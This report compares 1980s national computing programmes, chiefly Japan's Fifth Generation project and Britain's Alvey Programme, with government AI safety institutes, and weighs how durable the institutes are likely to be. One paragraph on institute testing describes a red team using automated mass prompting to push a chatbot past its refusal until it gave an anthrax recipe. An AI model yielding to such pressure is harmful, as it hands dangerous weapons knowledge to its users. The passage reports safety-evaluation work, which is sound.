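# What past national technology programmes suggest about the durability of government AI safety institutes

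## The programmes of the 1980s and the institutes founded since 2023

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain founded the first in November 2023, the United States announced its own the same week, and about a dozen other governments have since set up theirs. The institutes focus on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Newer models overtake these every few months, so an institute is useful only if it keeps its funding, staff and access to AI companies for years. It is unclear whether governments will keep the institutes going that long.

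In the early 1980s Japan, Britain and the United States each launched a national technology mission in advanced computing, a government programme with its own budget and term that was meant to make the country a leader in a technology. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, ran a joint programme. Most of these programmes fell short of their aims or ended without a full successor, and the usual explanations are staff turnover, changing political priorities or badly set goals. Those explanations need checking case by case before anyone applies them to AI safety institutes. The historians of the old programmes wrote long before the institutes existed, so any parallel below without a named author is this report's inference from separate records of the programmes and the institutes.

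### Japan's announcement and the programmes that followed

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced a state project to develop what it counted as the fifth generation of computers at a conference in October 1981, according to *Introduction to the fifth generation*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*. According to JIPDEC, a Japanese computing body, its committee under Tohru Moto-oka had spent two years from 1979 studying what sort of machine the 1990s would need. The committee settled on a computer that would draw inferences from stored knowledge, with many processors working at once. MITI's new research institute for the project, ICOT, opened in April 1982.

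The British, American and European records only partly support the usual story that the rest of the world then reacted to Japan. Philip Treleaven, a British computer scientist who assessed the project for ICOT, tells that story in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*. He writes that the government delegations left the conference convinced that Japan organised industrial research better than they did and might come to lead the world in computers, and that the European programmes followed "in response". Warren's *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, another assessment for ICOT, attributes the British programme and an American industry consortium to the perceived "threat" from Japan. Both men were describing the influence of the project they had come to assess.

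The British case fits best. *The Bureaucratic Imperative* (Ringrose, 1994), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with some eighty people, describes a delegation that Kenneth Baker, the minister for information technology, sent to Tokyo in October 1981 to look for joint ventures between British and Japanese firms. MITI's officials had no interest in joint ventures, but they wanted several British academics for their own project. The British officials went home "deeply shaken" and argued for a programme of their own. A committee under John Alvey of British Telecom began work in April 1982 and proposed five years of research at a cost of £350 million, of which the state would pay £200 million and industry the rest. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, disliked the idea, and the industry secretary recalled that she berated him over it in a cabinet committee. She gave way after the chairman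 of GEC, a large electronics firm, assured her that industry would pay its share, and the government announced the Alvey Programme on 28 April 1983.

Even here, Japan was only one cause. An executive at GEC had been pressing for such a programme before the delegation left, and Ringrose argues that civil servants designed Alvey largely to protect and enlarge their budgets. On that reading, Japan gave them an argument for a programme they already had a motive to create.

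The American programme is an even weaker example of a reaction to Japan's. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, suggested a big new research initiative to the agency's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, call it a coincidence that the Japanese were unveiling their plans at the same time. Cooper came to believe that the Fifth Generation posed no major threat to the United States, but he saw it as "a potent political lever for attracting new money". Kahn's first written proposal, in September 1982, justified its budget by competition with Japan. By the May 1983 version, the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the rival, but the research agenda was still built around the same three fields: microelectronics, computer architecture and artificial intelligence.

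Ringrose traces the European programme, Esprit, to a forecasting group inside the European Commission that recommended it in 1980, so it cannot have begun as a response to the conference. In the same year, the commissioner for industry called in the twelve largest European computing and electronics firms to discuss the state of their industry. Japan may still have helped Esprit win approval, since the member states approved a pilot phase only in December 1982. The British and European plans were also closely related. One industrialist who sat on the working parties of both told Ringrose that the quickest way to write the Alvey paper on microchips was to take the Esprit paper and strike out whatever concerned the French and German firms.

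Japan's 1981 announcement triggered one programme, helped win support for another and came too late to start the third. A programme that gets its money by pointing to a rival can count on that money only while the rival seems threatening, and nobody in London or Washington controlled how threatening Japan would seem in 1988.

The European Union's Lisbon Strategy dates from 2000, later than the programmes of the 1980s. It set targets for turning the Union into a "knowledge-based economy" but was not a single programme with its own budget, so it is useful here mainly for examining the possible effects of badly set goals.

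### Bletchley Park and the institutes

The British institute also grew out of an earlier body, the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street that year. He recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development had surprised even them. In November, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (the UK institute from here on; its official name is now the AI Security Institute). In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the minister responsible, Michelle Donelan, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". In the same document, the government promised to make the Taskforce "a permanent feature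 of the AI ecosystem" and to continue its 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, on condition that the institute could show it still needed the money.

Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the American counterpart in London on 1 November 2023, the summit's first day. The Commerce Department housed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where it remains, though it has been renamed twice.

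Other governments quickly followed, at least nominally. A year after Bletchley, *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, then the UK institute's director and chief technology officer, counted ten such bodies in a new International Network. Marta Granados Hernández, in a 2026 article for the think tank CEPA, lists the founding members as Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia, and says that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China later founded institutes. Membership is a loose measure of how many governments had working institutes. Australia joined at the network's launch in 2024 but, The New York Times reported, opened its own centre only in 2026, after Leung had travelled there to meet government leaders.

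The programmes of the 1980s spread because each government was trying to beat the others. An official who helped to plan Alvey admitted to Ringrose that the planners had deliberately kept the European Commission out, which he thought childish in hindsight. By contrast, the UK and US institutes signed a cooperation agreement in April 2024 and later tested models together. The institutes founded since 2023 were a response more to fear of AI than to fear of competitors. That could make support for them steadier, since AI keeps advancing whatever any one country does, but alarm about a technology can also fade.

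The table sets the bodies side by side.

| Body | Start and end | Sponsor | Budget at the time | In 2024 prices | Staff | Stated aim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | April 1982 to March 1993 | MITI | about ¥54bn | about ¥70bn | around 100 young engineers | computers for "knowledge-based information processing" | IPSJ Computer Museum; Ishikawa; FGCS Digital Archive |
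| Alvey (Britain) | April 1983, for five years | industry and defence ministries, science research council | £350m, of it £200m public | about £1.1bn, of it £600m public | central office of five civil servants and four industrialists | make British computing competitive with Japan and the US | Ringrose |
| Esprit (European Community) | 1982, for ten years | European Commission | 4.7bn ECU | not converted | a Commission task force | the same for the whole Community | Ringrose |
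| Strategic Computing (US) | 1983 to 1993 | DARPA | $1bn on top of existing computer research | about $2.6bn | DARPA's own programme managers | machine intelligence | Roland and Shiman |
| UK institute | November 2023, no end date | science and technology ministry | £100m at first, £360m by 2026 | – | about 100 | "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from AI advances | UK government; The New York Times |
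| US institute | November 2023, no end date | Commerce Department (NIST) | about $10m for 2026 | – | no figure from NIST | at present: test models for national-security risks, help industry write voluntary standards | NIST; The New York Times |

The Japanese figures come from *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*, by the Information Processing Society of Japan's Computer Museum, and *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). Ishikawa gives ¥54.15 billion and converts it to $416.54 million, at 130 yen to the dollar.

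The figures in 2024 prices were calculated for this report by multiplying each budget by the rise in that country's official consumer price index between the middle of the programme and 2024. The American index averaged 118.3 in 1988 and 313.7 in 2024, which gives a factor of 2.65. British prices have roughly tripled since 1985, and Japanese prices have risen by a little over a quarter since 1987. Esprit is not converted because the official index for Europe as a whole begins only in the 1990s. The conversions are rough because the spending was spread over several years and consumer prices are a poor guide to the cost of computers and engineers.

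Strategic Computing spent roughly $250 million a year in 2024 money, about twenty-five times what the US institute receives in 2026. The gap is partly because designing new chips and parallel computers costs far more than testing systems that others have paid to build.

### What an institute does

The UK government gave its institute three jobs at the start: to test advanced AI systems, to do and encourage basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public.

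Ilott and Leung describe tests that use automated question sets to gauge quickly what a model can do, and "red-teaming", in which specialists probe the model in depth. Uplift studies work much like medical trials. Ordinary users, such as novices or computer science students, attempt part of a harmful task with an AI's help, and researchers measure how much the help improves their chances of success. In 2026, a New York Times reporter watched a red team test a chatbot that refused to list the ingredients for making anthrax. The team used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually produced a recipe. The institute shares such findings with the developer. According to the article for CEPA, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users to develop biological weapons, and all of them were fixed before OpenAI released the model. Such pre-deployment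 testing depends on the developer giving the institute early access to the model.

The UK institute has published Inspect, its software for running tests, for anyone to use. It has also served as the secretariat for an international scientific review of AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the US institute's present tasks, which include unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and assessments of foreign systems. In 2026 the US institute assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. The developer had released the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so evaluators did not need its permission to test it.

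Neither institute certifies or licenses anything. According to its founding document, the UK institute is not a regulator, will not designate any system as "safe" and has no responsibility for decisions to release one. Ilott and Leung also write that the institute's tests are not "government safety certificates". Unlike a medicines regulator, which can keep a drug off the market, the UK institute can only report its findings to the company and its own government. The New York Times reported that its researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained. The US institute also works through voluntary agreements with developers.

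### Failure and durability

Calling one of the old programmes a failure can mean either that it missed its technical target or that no industry followed. Strategic Computing missed its target. Roland and Shiman write that it "never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised", though they credit it with remarkable technical successes. A programme can also meet every specification and still fail in the second sense, if its machines work in the laboratory but few firms want them. According to ICOT's own history, in the FGCS Digital Archive, the Fifth Generation project "achieved its initial goal" of building a prototype, but this doesn't show whether anyone went on to buy such computers.

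Or they may mean that no successor programme, funding or body was ready to carry on the work when the term ended. On this point the programmes did better than their reputation suggests. Japan paid for a two-year follow-on, and a smaller group kept distributing the results until the 1998 financial year, as the FGCS Digital Archive shows. Strategic Computing passed into a federal initiative for high-performance computing. *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review in Times Higher Education, notes that the emphasis on AI had gone by then, so a successor can keep the funding without keeping the original purpose.

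These tests apply unevenly to the institutes. An institute has no machine to deliver by a fixed date and can never finish a goal like "minimise surprise", so it is hard to show that it has missed a technical target. The closest equivalent to an industry that follows a programme is a developer that acts on an institute's findings, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. The question of a successor does apply, at least in Britain, where the funding promised in 2023 runs out at the end of the decade.

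Durability is therefore a more useful question for the institutes, but it also has more than one meaning. An institute can survive as an organisation, as the US one has. In June 2025 the commerce secretary re-established it under a new name, and it is still an office of NIST.

An institute may lose its skilled staff and tools while it survives, or they may outlast it. ICOT's researchers came on secondment from Japanese companies and went back after about three years. Warren counts this as a benefit to Japan, because they took research habits back to their companies, but it also meant that ICOT kept losing the people it had trained. The follow-on project rewrote the main software for ordinary computers so that it would outlive ICOT's special machines, but some of the programs in the archive no longer run on any computer.

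The job a body was founded to do can outlast the body itself. Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce lasted about seven months, but its safety research continued without a break in the UK institute. Its two other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and building up Britain's own AI capabilities, went to the parent ministry. An institute could also outlast its job, which is harder to spot from outside. It could keep its offices, its budget and most of its staff while companies quietly stopped giving it models to test before release.

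## The Fifth Generation project and its ten-year technical goal

Japan's Fifth Generation project reached its main technical target, but the computers that reached it had hardly any users outside the project. The goal itself and an early decision about how to program the machine explain the lack of users better than funding or engineering problems do, since the money came every year and the engineers built the machine they had promised.

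### A target in inferences per second

MITI's planning committee and its subgroups met well over a hundred times before the project began. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reprints an account of the outcome by Koichi Furukawa, a former research director at ICOT. The committee wanted a prototype with a thousand processors that could perform between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS). An inference is roughly one application of a rule or a fact. A workstation of the time could perform about 100,000 a second, and Warren puts the best speed in Prolog, the leading logic language, at only 40,000. Even the bottom of the range meant at least a thousandfold gain in ten years.

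The plan gave three years to basic technology, four to small and medium-sized subsystems and three to the complete prototype. Halfway through the last phase the planners added a year for testing and improving the whole system, so the project ran for eleven years.

The state paid for all of it. *組織的知識創造の過程と研究マネジメントのメカニズム* (Matsuda, 1993), a study of ICOT's management that draws on interviews with its leaders, describes how MITI hired ICOT to do the research and approved its plan each year, while ICOT hired computer makers to build the machines. MITI also had to win the money from the Ministry of Finance each year. By Furukawa's figures, it got about ¥8 billion for the first phase (¥2.7 billion a year), ¥22 billion for the second (¥5.5 billion a year), ¥21 billion for 1989 to 1991 (¥7 billion a year) and ¥3.6 billion for the extra year. Annual funding therefore fell only at the end. A ministry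 that was losing interest is unlikely to have increased its spending this way, so changed political priorities explain little in the Japanese case.

### Logic programming

In most programming languages the programmer writes down the steps that the computer should take. In logic programming the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer looks for a proof. This is a complete program in Prolog:

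```
parent(taro, hanako).
parent(hanako, ken).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines mean that Taro is a parent of Hanako and that Hanako is a parent of Ken. The third line is a rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. To find Taro's grandchildren, a user types `grandparent(taro, Z)`. The computer applies the rule with Taro as X, finds Hanako as a possible Y, finds that Ken is Hanako's child, and returns "Ken". This takes three inferences. If the user types `grandparent(X, ken)` instead, the same three lines give Ken's grandparents, although nobody wrote instructions for that question.

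A logic program states what is true and leaves the order of the steps largely open. In principle, a computer with many processors can therefore divide the search among them, with each processor trying a different fact or rule. Robert Kowalski, one of the founders of the field, made this point about the Japanese project in *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*, and added that logic programming was also useful for databases and for specifying software. The approach attracted ICOT because one idea might solve two hard problems. If engineers could build a parallel machine that made inferences very fast, and researchers could write human knowledge down as rules, the machine could run the knowledge directly.

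### What the parallel language gave up

Prolog was poorly suited to parallel machines. Furukawa writes that it had no notion of concurrency, in which several processes run at once and pass messages to each other. ICOT looked abroad for alternatives and, according to Matsuda, invited Ehud Shapiro, who had designed the language Concurrent Prolog, and Keith Clark and Steve Gregory, two British researchers with a rival language, for about a month of argument. Kazunori Ueda, an ICOT researcher, built trial versions of Concurrent Prolog to find its flaws. He then went through its definition line by line until he thought of a simpler language, Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC). ICOT made GHC the core of its own language, KL1.

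GHC is a "committed-choice" language, which means that a program picks one option that passes a quick test, called a guard, and permanently drops the others. If the program above also listed Taro as a parent of Jiro, who has no children, a Prolog system looking for Taro's grandchildren may try Jiro first, find nothing, and then go back and try Hanako. A direct translation of the program into GHC could settle on Jiro and report failure, even though Taro has a grandchild.

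Committing makes parallel computing much simpler, because no processor has to withdraw an answer that others are already using. It also suits an operating system, which can't take back a page it has printed. But when a program answers "no", the statement it was asked to prove may still be true. A programmer who wants all the answers also has to write the search by hand, which is work the computer was supposed to take over.

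Warren argued that KL1 was a poor compromise, too low-level for most users but still too high-level to serve as an efficient bottom layer for other languages. Ueda, in *Concurrent Logic/Constraint Programming*, defends the approach as simple, elegant and very stable, but concedes that many people think it has "rather little to do with" the rest of logic programming. Another evaluator, in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, came to agree with Warren that a richer language would be a better starting point, but added that this was "with hindsight".

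### How the decision became permanent

Furukawa calls GHC the most important achievement for the project's success, because KL1 let ICOT split the work between people building hardware for the language and people writing software in it at the same time. This split also made the language very hard to give up. Changing languages in 1988, for example, would have meant redesigning the processors and rewriting the operating system, whose first version had about 44,000 lines of KL1, and the programs that ran on it.

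Nitta, who headed ICOT's seventh laboratory and was responsible for developing applications, told Matsuda that his researchers could choose their topics and methods freely as long as they used ICOT's own software and hardware. He said that persuading them to accept this condition was hard work for a middle manager.

Warren blamed the planning. "Ten years of basic research cannot be tightly laid down in advance", he wrote, and he thought the fixed phases and hardware deadlines had kept ICOT from reconsidering its direction. According to ICOT's *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, however, ICOT was to draw up the detailed plan for each phase at the end of the previous one, and its budget was to depend on results.

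The two accounts can be reconciled. MITI's committee on the project explained in its final evaluation report, *第五世代コンピュータ・プロジェクト 最終評価報告書* (1993), that ICOT did change its plans. Work on speech and images fell away in the middle phase, and ICOT later took up genetics and legal reasoning, which the first plan had not mentioned. But ICOT kept the logic language, the special machine and the target in inferences per second. A review every three or four years could have questioned these too, but they were going well by the agreed measure. Governments could make the same mistake with an AI safety institute if they judged it by, for example, the number of models it tests, since that number can keep rising after the tests stop being informative.

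### The machines and their speeds

ICOT and the computer makers built five models of the Parallel Inference Machine (PIM), with just over 1,000 processors between them. The largest, PIM/p, had 512 processors and reached 156 million inferences per second. PIM/m reached 153 million with 256. The MITI committee said this was about a hundred times the speed of a large general-purpose computer and the fastest in the world.

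Both models exceeded the lower end of the 1981 target, 100 million, by half. The upper end, 1 billion, was still far off, though the committee's report lists only the lower figure as the original goal. These are also peak speeds, and Warren notes that an inference in KL1 is not quite as powerful as one in Prolog. He still thought the result "quite remarkable", given that large parallel machines hardly existed when the project began. The committee was more lenient about the plan's "knowledge base machine", counting that goal as met because the PIM had a file system.

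ICOT's researchers wrote about twenty experimental applications. The committee reports these results, among others:

| Program | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MGTP | proved mathematical theorems | over 200 times faster on 256 processors than on one; settled part of an open problem in algebra |
| HELIC-II | suggested how criminal law might apply to a new case | search for similar precedents took about 3 minutes on 64 processors, over 2 hours on one |
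| Logic simulator | checked chip designs | 166 times faster on 256 processors; took about three person-months to write |
| Protein comparison | found similarities between protein sequences | about 85 times faster on 256 processors than an older, sequential method |
| Go program | played the board game Go | fourth in the 1992 world computer championship, in a version for a single processor |

Several of these were real advances, and HELIC-II could solve some problems from Japan's bar examination. But most of the speed figures compare ICOT's machine with itself, which shows how well it divided up its work. A buyer would need a comparison with the best ordinary computer, and Warren asked for more such comparisons in 1992.

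The committee's report contains a few comparisons with other systems, with mixed results. On one processor, MGTP was two to five times as fast as the leading American theorem prover running on a Sun workstation, largely because it used a better algorithm. On 256 processors it was 400 to 1,000 times as fast. ICOT's equation solver did less well. On the hardest benchmark in the report, it needed 443 minutes on one special processor and 66 on sixteen, about a quarter less than the 90 minutes a rival program needed on a single processor.

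### Why firms did not adopt the results

Ordinary computers caught up while ICOT was building special ones. Furukawa reports that the speed of a single inference processor quadrupled every three years. If commercial chips improved at the same rate, a special design that began five times faster would lose its lead in about three and a half years, roughly the length of one project phase. Warren wrote in 1992 that advanced commercial processors already equalled or beat ICOT's single-processor machines. He thought it "very possible" that commercial parallel computers would come close to the PIM if someone moved ICOT's software onto them.

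ICOT gave its software away, but until 1993 nobody outside could easily use it. The larger programs needed ICOT's own machines, and a version for ordinary Unix computers was good only for learning the language. Britain's industry ministry required firms to pay half the cost of any research it supported, and Warren doubted that British firms would pay for work that ran only on custom hardware. The two-year follow-on project was meant to remove this dependence on custom hardware, but by then firms had even less reason to switch to an unfamiliar language.

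*ICOT Evaluation Report* (Tick, 1992) makes the best case for the hardware. Tick, an American computer scientist who had worked at ICOT, points out that Japanese companies had no experience of designing microprocessors when the project began and gained some by building the PIMs, though he admits that they could presumably have gained it from a more conventional machine. Many people in 1982 thought parallel computing was a dream, but it was entering the market by 1993. The planners were right about it, though they wrongly thought it needed special machines.

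The planners had picked a speed target that engineers could measure and reach, but speed may have been the wrong goal because the lack of background knowledge was a bigger obstacle. In the first half of the project, ICOT built systems that held conversations using a set of suitable example sentences. Its researchers concluded that to go further, a computer would need a vast amount of knowledge about the world, which more inferences per second could not supply. ICOT left other projects, among them Cyc in the United States, to collect that knowledge. The MITI committee observes that in 1982 people had expected practical knowledge-processing systems fairly soon, and concedes that many problems remained eleven years later.

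### Researchers on loan

Of the possible explanations, the Japanese record best tests staff turnover, because ICOT's researchers were on loan and were meant to leave. Those on loan were under 35. Matsuda counts 41 researchers from 11 organisations at the start and 95 from 19 at the peak. In earlier national projects, MITI had mostly given topics and money to separate organisations. This time it wanted a single laboratory under strong leadership, partly because Japan had few researchers in the field and needed to train more.

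Young researchers came on loan for three or four years, so the project went through about three sets of them, and a typical researcher saw only one phase. Warren lists this turnover among ICOT's handicaps. Another was that, as he understood it, ICOT could not choose most of its own staff. It is hard to tell how much the turnover hurt the project. ICOT reached its speed target, and the decisions Warren regrets, on KL1 and the special hardware, shaped the whole project, whose leaders mostly stayed. Furukawa was there from 1982 to 1992, according to a *Biography Summary*, and ICOT extended the loans of its most important researchers. Stable leadership may even have helped keep the early decisions in place, though that is a guess.

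The firms that lent staff to the project benefited from it. Tick describes engineers from rival companies working side by side, using electronic mail, which was unusual in Japanese firms, and publishing their results. An unusually large share earned doctorates, and several became professors. Some changed employers, in a country where people expected to stay with one company for life, and Tick thinks this surprised some of the lenders. Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, judge that a temporary institute with borrowed staff was an effective way to get around the low mobility of Japanese researchers. They consider the spread of knowledge the project's most important result.

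Statistical evidence on Japanese research consortia in general supports this. Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, found that firms that often joined government-sponsored consortia spent more on research and got more out of it, partly because knowledge passed between members. Their data cover many consortia, so the result is weak evidence about ICOT in particular.

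ICOT's reliance on borrowed staff probably mattered most when the project was ending. Warren urged MITI not to lose ICOT's "nucleus of highly gifted people" and suggested a much smaller institute with long-term staff. Tick wanted a permanent national institute of computer science that could hire straight from the universities, but expected few supporters because no single university, national laboratory or company would gain from it. MITI settled for the two-year follow-on. From 1995, a small body called AITEC awarded research contracts to continue the work on parallel software. Most of ICOT's researchers had jobs to return to, so closing it put few people out of work, and few had a strong personal reason to fight for it. An AI safety institute with mostly borrowed staff would be easy to close for the same reason.

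### The argument over whether it failed

Popular accounts judge the project harshly. Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* calls it a "disastrous failure" and says the market ignored its computer both in Japan and abroad. The MITI committee concluded that the project had fully met the original expectations and set a model for national projects, but MITI was the sponsor, so this verdict deserves some suspicion. The 1992 evaluations are more useful because they contain real criticism, but they are not independent either. Tick had been ICOT's guest, and Warren used his evaluation to offer further collaboration.

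In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel wrote that the project's economic impact was "probably close to zero" and that by an economist's test it would count as a total failure. He rejected that test because basic research takes many years to pay off, and he predicted that the long-run impact would probably be enormous. His prediction has not come true. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, which learn from data, and logic programming has little part in them.

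Colin Garvey defends the project on different grounds in *Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Fifth Generation*, an article in the *Pacific Historical Review*. Garvey argues that the project never planned a commercial product. American computer experts still presented it as an economic threat, and people later remembered it as a failure. The newspaper account contradicts Garvey's claim about the product, since it mentions a roadmap for selling the machine by 1991. Furukawa's list of the original goals favours Garvey, because it contains a set of technologies and a prototype but no product. Furukawa also says the planners wanted to stop catching up with foreign industry and start contributing to world science, but he wrote that in 1993, when he knew how the project had turned out.

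Garvey refutes the charge that the project failed to sell computers, but not the charge that it failed to deliver what the planners did promise, which was computers that could process knowledge in ways ordinary ones could not. ICOT's defence against that second charge is weak, because its best programs were experiments and its special machines had lost much of their advantage by the time they were finished. Its defence is much stronger on training and basic research. Warren, who criticised nearly every major design decision, still called the project "a considerable success" and blamed its reputation on an announcement that had raised impossible hopes. Odagiri and colleagues also found benefits, but doubted that the project could be a model for later ones.

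MITI was already planning its next programme, Real World Computing, when the government presented the Fifth Generation's results. Hwang (1992), in *제 5세대 컴퓨터 硏究의 功過*, a Korean policy review, reports that the new programme's founding committee met on 19 and 20 May 1992 to discuss the coming ten years of research. The conference on the Fifth Generation's results opened on 1 June.

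## The Alvey Programme and what happened when its five years ended

Britain's Alvey Programme had committed all its money by February 1987, but the government did not announce a successor until January 1988, and the successor had less than half as much public money a year. This was mainly because ministers did not want to pay for industrial research close to the market, though staff turnover also did some damage. The ministers' position was only partly a change of priorities, since the prime minister had been reluctant from the start.

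### From the Tokyo mission to a programme

The official mission to Tokyo in October 1981 created a political opening for the programme, but some of the groundwork was older. *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher 1987), a doctoral thesis based on 61 interviews, traces Alvey to both Tokyo and Swindon, the home of the Science and Engineering Research Council (SERC). SERC funded university research and had already brought universities and firms together on computing projects. In August 1981, Robert Kowalski met an executive from GEC and a defence scientist at Imperial College. The defence scientist was calling for an inquiry into artificial intelligence by November.

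John Alvey's committee had twelve members, mostly from computer suppliers and the civil service, and none from firms that bought computers. It received 115 submissions, 52 of them from universities and polytechnics. Alvey wanted to start from the market, but after arguing for this for about an hour at the first meeting, he gave up and agreed to talk about "enabling technologies" instead. He tells the story in *Alvey: Britain's Strategic Computing Initiative*, an insiders' account by Brian Oakley, who ran the programme, and the journalist Kenneth Owen. Ostler, who had spent two years as an official in the directorate that succeeded Alvey's, quotes the story in *The Alvey Programme* (1990), a critical review of the book.

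The committee reported in September 1982 and chose four research areas:

- very large-scale integration, or fitting more circuits onto a microchip
- software engineering, which meant better methods of writing large programs
- intelligent knowledge-based systems, the official name for much of artificial intelligence
- the man-machine interface, which covered speech, images, displays and ease of use.

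Oakley later called the last of the four areas "something of a ragbag". The committee had meant the areas as an outline, but he made them permanent by appointing a director for each.

The committee proposed spending £350 million, with £50 million for research in universities and the rest for research in industry. In the April 1983 statement, printed in Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament, the government agreed to pay for all of the university work and half of the industrial work. The Department of Industry provided £110 million of the government's share, SERC £50 million and the Ministry of Defence £40 million. In June 1983 the Department of Industry merged with the Department of Trade to form the Department of Trade and Industry (DTI).

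The committee had wanted the state to pay 90 per cent of the cost of some industrial projects. Ministers refused because they thought a firm that paid only a tenth would not care enough about the result. Keliher argues that the refusal weakened the programme. With 90 per cent grants to offer, the directorate could have told a company to follow its plan or lose the money to a rival. At 50 per cent it had much less leverage, and the large firms could steer the programme towards work that suited them. Both arguments are plausible. When a government pays a larger share, it has more control over the research, but the firm has less reason to use the results.

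The departments also had to pay their shares from their existing budgets. That made the programme easier to approve, but each department could find other uses for the money when the five years ended.

### Rules, aims and dates

Firms had to work with partners, usually other firms and universities. They had to share results within each project and license them on reasonable terms to others in the programme. The directorate often chose the partners itself, sometimes pairing direct competitors, and these "shotgun weddings" caused many disputes over contracts. The directorate would not pay a project until the partners had signed an agreement, which in some cases took the lawyers months. The defence ministry's office for electronic components handled the microchip contracts and was willing to pay before the partners signed, which made it popular with industry.

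By the end of 1986 the directorate had committed £150 million to 198 projects involving 115 firms. It also spent almost £12 million on 116 university projects that were more speculative. Each university project had an adviser from industry, known as an "uncle", to keep the researchers in touch with practical needs.

The programme had no agreed aim. When Keliher asked participants what it was for, some said it was to cut the cost of research, and others said it was to meet the Japanese and American threat or to secure Britain's supply of chips. A member of the committee conceded that it had set objectives only "in a hand-waving way". Keliher suspects that this vagueness suited the programme's leaders, since critics could not accuse them of missing a target. But it probably hurt them later, because Alvey's supporters had no agreed measure of success to show a sceptical Treasury when they asked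 for more money, whereas ICOT could at least point to its inferences per second.

The programme's official five years ran from June 1983 to June 1988, but sources give different dates. Archives Hub's *Alvey Programme*, a catalogue entry for the programme's papers, gives 1983 to 1987, which matches Oakley's time as director. Others give 1984 to 1990, which better fits the period of research, because the directorate announced its first major contract in April 1984 and many projects were due to continue well after the programme's formal end.

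### A directorate of borrowed staff

One civil servant told Keliher that Margaret Thatcher thought "one man and a girl" could run the programme, and newspapers reported a limit of five full-time staff. Oakley persuaded the three sponsoring bodies to provide ten people each, and officials agreed not to tell Thatcher. The directorate had about fifty staff by 1986 but was still short of clerks, and a DTI inspection that year found secretaries working up to twelve hours a day.

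Four of the eight original directors were on secondment from companies. They could approve grants of up to £250,000 on their own authority, sometimes for projects in which their employer was a partner, although contentious cases went to all the directors. Keliher does not suggest that anyone abused this power. One clear advantage of the arrangement was that the large firms came to regard the directorate as their own. A senior DTI official, who found the directorate's independence infuriating, admitted that it controlled its spending less strictly than an ordinary division but had probably achieved more.

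But the rest of the department learned little from the programme. The inspectors noted that the DTI's own electronics and computing divisions took little direct part, though the DTI was paying more than half of the public money. Much of what the directorate learned about running such research therefore stayed with people who were going to leave.

Keliher's record of the directors shows how quickly they left:

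| Post | First director came from | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | DTI | replaced April 1985 |
| Communications | Logica, a software firm | replaced October 1985 |
| Microchips | Ministry of Defence | replaced March 1986 |
| Man-machine interface | Plessey, an electronics firm | left by July 1986; other directors divided up the work |
| Software engineering | ICL, a computer maker | replaced September 1986 by a stopgap, who stayed until December |
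| Knowledge-based systems | SERC | replaced October 1986 |
| Large demonstration projects | GEC | stayed; acting head from October 1987 |
| Whole programme | DTI, previously SERC | retired October 1987 |

Six of the eight had left by the end of 1986. None of the six could have served more than about forty months, which is close to the usual length of a loan to ICOT. No similar count appears to exist for the rest of the staff.

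Keliher thought the changes made little difference, because the directorate had already approved most of the projects. That seems right for the research already under way. Some of the experience also remained at first, because two of the original directors helped to draft the plan for a successor. The clearest loss, which came later, was the idea that artificial intelligence needed ten years of support. Alvey's committee had argued for this in 1982 because the research was difficult, and Oakley's book describes the plan for the field as a ten-year one. By the time Ostler became responsible for the field in 1988, the idea had been "completely lost to the tradition".

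Turnover may not fully explain this. The new directorate had so little money that it might have dropped a ten-year plan even if everyone had remembered it. It also kept some experience from Alvey, since its head, Timothy Walker, appears to be the Tim Walker who had been Alvey's first director of administration.

### The Bide committee's plan

Academics and industrialists at SERC began to discuss a successor in April 1985, less than two years into the programme. That summer, Geoffrey Pattie, the minister for information technology, told the first Alvey conference that industry should take the lead and form a working group. In October another minister, John Butcher, told an MP that the government would need to weigh any proposals against plans for European collaboration, according to Hansard (1985). European collaboration was therefore a possible alternative to a second British programme well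 before anyone had proposed one in detail.

The working group, officially called the IT86 committee, met from February 1986 under Sir Austin Bide of the drug company Glaxo. Its 26 members included people from Barclays Bank and the supermarket chain Sainsbury's, so this time the users of computers had a say. With its sub-committees and working parties, it involved 135 people.

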